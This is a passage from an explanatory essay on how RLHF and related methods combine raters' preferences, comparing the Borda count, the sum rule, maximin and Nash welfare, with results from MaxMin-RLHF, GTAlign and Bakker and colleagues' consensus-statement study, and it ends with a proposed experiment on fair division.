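B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. Without C among the answers, A would have won. A also wins if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues say is common practice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same link to the Borda count in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

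The Borda count differs from the sum rule. If the 55 raters value A at 100 and B at 10, and the 45 value B at 12 and A at 10, A has by far the larger total. Practical reward models can depart even further from the standard rules, because the same parameters must score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which violates weak Pareto.

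### What one choice per rater hides

Developers typically don't record which rater made which choice, so the data look the same as if each choice came from a different person. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the information this loses by comparing two answers. One gives everyone a utility of 2, while the other gives half the raters 3 and half 1. The table extends their example to three populations.

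| Population | Utilities from A | Utilities from B | Raters picking A | Sum rule | Maximin and Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 50% | Tie | Tie |
| Split, A is equal | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 50% | Tie | A |
| Split, B is equal | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 50% | Tie | B |

Each pair of numbers gives the utilities of the two halves of the population. Indifferent raters pick at random, and in the split populations each half picks its own favorite, so the data look the same in all three. Multiplying the utilities by a hundred, so that the two halves felt strongly, wouldn't change the data. Both answers have the same total utility within each population, so the sum rule ranks them equally whichever population produced the data. An egalitarian planner would need to know which population it was, and more data of this kind wouldn't help.

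In general, the data don't show which option the sum rule would choose either. Suppose 60% of raters pick A and 40% pick B. If each rater gains one point from their preferred option, A has the larger total. If those who prefer B gain ten points each while the others still gain one, B has the larger total.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable result for the sum rule under stronger assumptions. It assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that the squares of each rater's weights add up to 1, and that the researcher can choose pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features. A rater who cares much more about brevity than warmth will pick the shorter answer even when it is much colder, so choices across varied pairs reveal the average weights. One choice per rater is therefore enough to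 find the answer with the highest average utility.

One choice per rater isn't enough to tell how utility is distributed. For example, half the raters in one population might like brevity while the other half dislike it just as strongly, and a second population might be divided in the same way over warmth. Every comparison would split 50–50 in both populations, so their choices wouldn't tell us which was which. But a very short answer of neutral warmth would give half the first population a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while everyone in the second would get 0.

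### Which data would remove the ambiguity

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyze two inexpensive additions to a single forced choice: asking the same rater again and letting raters abstain. These additions make it possible to distinguish three extreme cases that look the same under a single forced choice.

| Population | One forced choice | Same rater asked twice | Abstention allowed |
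|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice is random | 50–50 | Half change their answer | Nobody abstains |
| Two camps with firm views | 50–50 | Nobody changes | Nobody abstains |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | Half change their answer | Everyone abstains |

Asking raters the same question twice also measures how firm the camps are. If each rater picks their own side's favorite 90% of the time, two answers from the same rater disagree 18% of the time, while answers from two different raters disagree 50% of the time. The gap of 32 percentage points is the disagreement due to lasting differences between raters.

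Repeating the comparison with the same raters would distinguish the indifferent population in the earlier table from the two split ones, but it couldn't tell the split ones apart. Asking raters how much better their favorite is wouldn't help either, because in both split populations half the raters gain one point from A over B and half lose one. The split populations differ only in their levels of utility, which matter for maximin but not for the sum rule, and even a detailed comparison between two answers measures only the difference in utility.

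Ge and colleagues' model assumes the utility levels, because its features and the limit on its weights fix everyone's zero and scale. Under these assumptions, they prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences. A single graded question, such as whether the rater strongly prefers one answer, is also enough for almost any definition of "strongly". In the brevity example, two comparisons reveal the two camps because a rater who picks the shorter answer in one pair will also do so in the next. A developer could then apply maximin, Nash welfare or any other rule to the estimated utilities. Without these assumptions, raters would have to score each answer on a scale that means the same to everyone.

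Halpern and colleagues list other sources of information, including which of three answers a rater picks as best and how long the rater takes to decide. But the simplest step is to record which choices came from the same rater.

### Systems with an explicit rule

Some systems keep people's preferences separate and combine them with a stated rule. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example. Small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, drafted 16 consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. The designers could then have the system select a statement by the sum rule, Nash welfare or maximin.

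Selection increased agreement on questions that divided the group. Everyone agreed at least somewhat with the sum rule's statements in 40.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% for statements from the same model without selection. But changing the rule made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. In the only comparison with a clear result, the sum rule's statements had higher minimum agreement than maximin's, even though maximin aims to raise the minimum.

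Bakker and colleagues suggest that the sum rule already raised agreement among dissenters, leaving little for maximin to add. Prediction errors may also explain the result, because maximin relies on the lowest predicted score, so one bad prediction can decide the outcome, while errors partly cancel in an average. Excluding people's opinions from the model's input had a clearer effect than changing the rule. Those excluded rated their agreement with the model's statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

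In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the rule during training. Their method groups raters by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly trains the language model to improve the result for whichever group is doing worst. They tested it on Tulu 2 7B, a small model now well behind current ones, with GPT-4 simulating the raters and judging the results. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's by each group's standards. Where the groups differ in size, Group A is the majority.

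| Training | Dataset 1: A, B | Dataset 2: A, B | Dataset 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over two reward models | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten A raters per B rater | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

With a ten-to-one majority, ordinary training produced a model that was worse for the minority than the original. Maximin avoided this with no apparent loss for the majority. However, the maximin version also used a separate reward model for each group, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from maximin itself. Maximizing the sum of the same two reward models would help separate the two effects. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, criticizes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train and computationally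 intensive.

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a product rule to an unusual pair of parties, the user and the language model. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model with the reward √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's "welfare". Both combine answer quality with brevity. U also rewards short reasoning, while L also rewards following a prescribed reasoning format and building a good payoff table. L therefore measures what the designers wanted from the model and isn't evidence about the model's interests. The table averages the paper's results over four datasets.

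| Reward used in training | U | L | U + L | √(U × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U only | 0.584 | 0.531 | 1.115 | 0.538 |
| L only | 0.414 | 0.782 | 1.196 | 0.552 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.482 | 0.752 | 1.234 | 0.591 |
| Product | 0.540 | 0.751 | 1.291 | 0.634 |

Zhu and colleagues call the last column "social welfare" and report that the product reward raised it by 7.2%. That score favors the product reward because it uses the same formula. More surprisingly, the product reward also produced a higher sum on all four datasets than the reward designed to maximize the sum. A different trade-off between U and L can't explain that. The product may have been easier to optimize, or the training runs may have differed by chance. Human raters preferred GTAlign to the original model and to one trained on example answers, but that study didn't include the version trained on the sum.

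### Combining raters and dividing goods

All these methods combine the preferences of raters or other parties over a model's answers, whereas the utilities that matter when a user asks the model to divide goods are those of the people in the prompt. The rule for combining preferences can easily differ from the rule the model learns for dividing goods. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think (45, 65) is the fairer division of the three goods and 30 favor (80, 40). Ordinary pooled training follows the majority and so teaches the model the maximin division. If both groups in MaxMin-RLHF favored (80, 40), training with maximin would teach the sum rule's division.

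The Borda result therefore does not show that models will maximize totals, nor does MaxMin-RLHF show that its models will protect the worst-off person in a prompt. Training could transfer in this way, since a model trained to satisfy the least satisfied group might learn to compromise more generally. But the three systems were evaluated on consensus statements, answer style and answer quality, not divisions of goods.

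The other evidence is indirect. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the choice of raters and the way their disagreements are handled can change a model's behavior. Fine-tuning on human judgments about fair shares and kidney allocation also changed models' answers to similar questions, but those experiments varied the content of the training data, not the rule for combining raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their methods to people's preferences about allocating kidneys and donated food. The answers there are allocations, but the rule still combines the views of the people consulted, who are not the patients waiting for a kidney.

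An experiment could test the connection directly:

1. Recruit two groups of raters who disagree about matters unrelated to division, such as length and tone, and fit a reward model to each group.
2. Train copies of one language model on the sum of the two rewards and other copies on the lower of the two, with several training runs for each rule.
3. Check that the two rules produced different behavior on length and tone, since Bakker and colleagues' null result shows that they may not.
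4. Ask every copy, and the original model, to choose fair divisions from menus on which the sum rule and maximin disagree. Menus avoid confusing a preference with a failure to find the right division.
5. Repeat the training with added comparisons of divisions, in which most raters in both groups favor the sum rule's division in one version and the maximin division in the other.

If the copies trained with maximin chose more maximin divisions in step 4, the rule for combining raters' preferences would have carried over to a task absent from training. The tester should then swap the two groups' preferences and repeat the comparison, in case one group's favored tone had made the model more generous. If the copies differed only after step 5, and followed the raters' favored division under both training rules, the raters' opinions about fairness would explain the models' choices better than the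 rule for combining those opinions.
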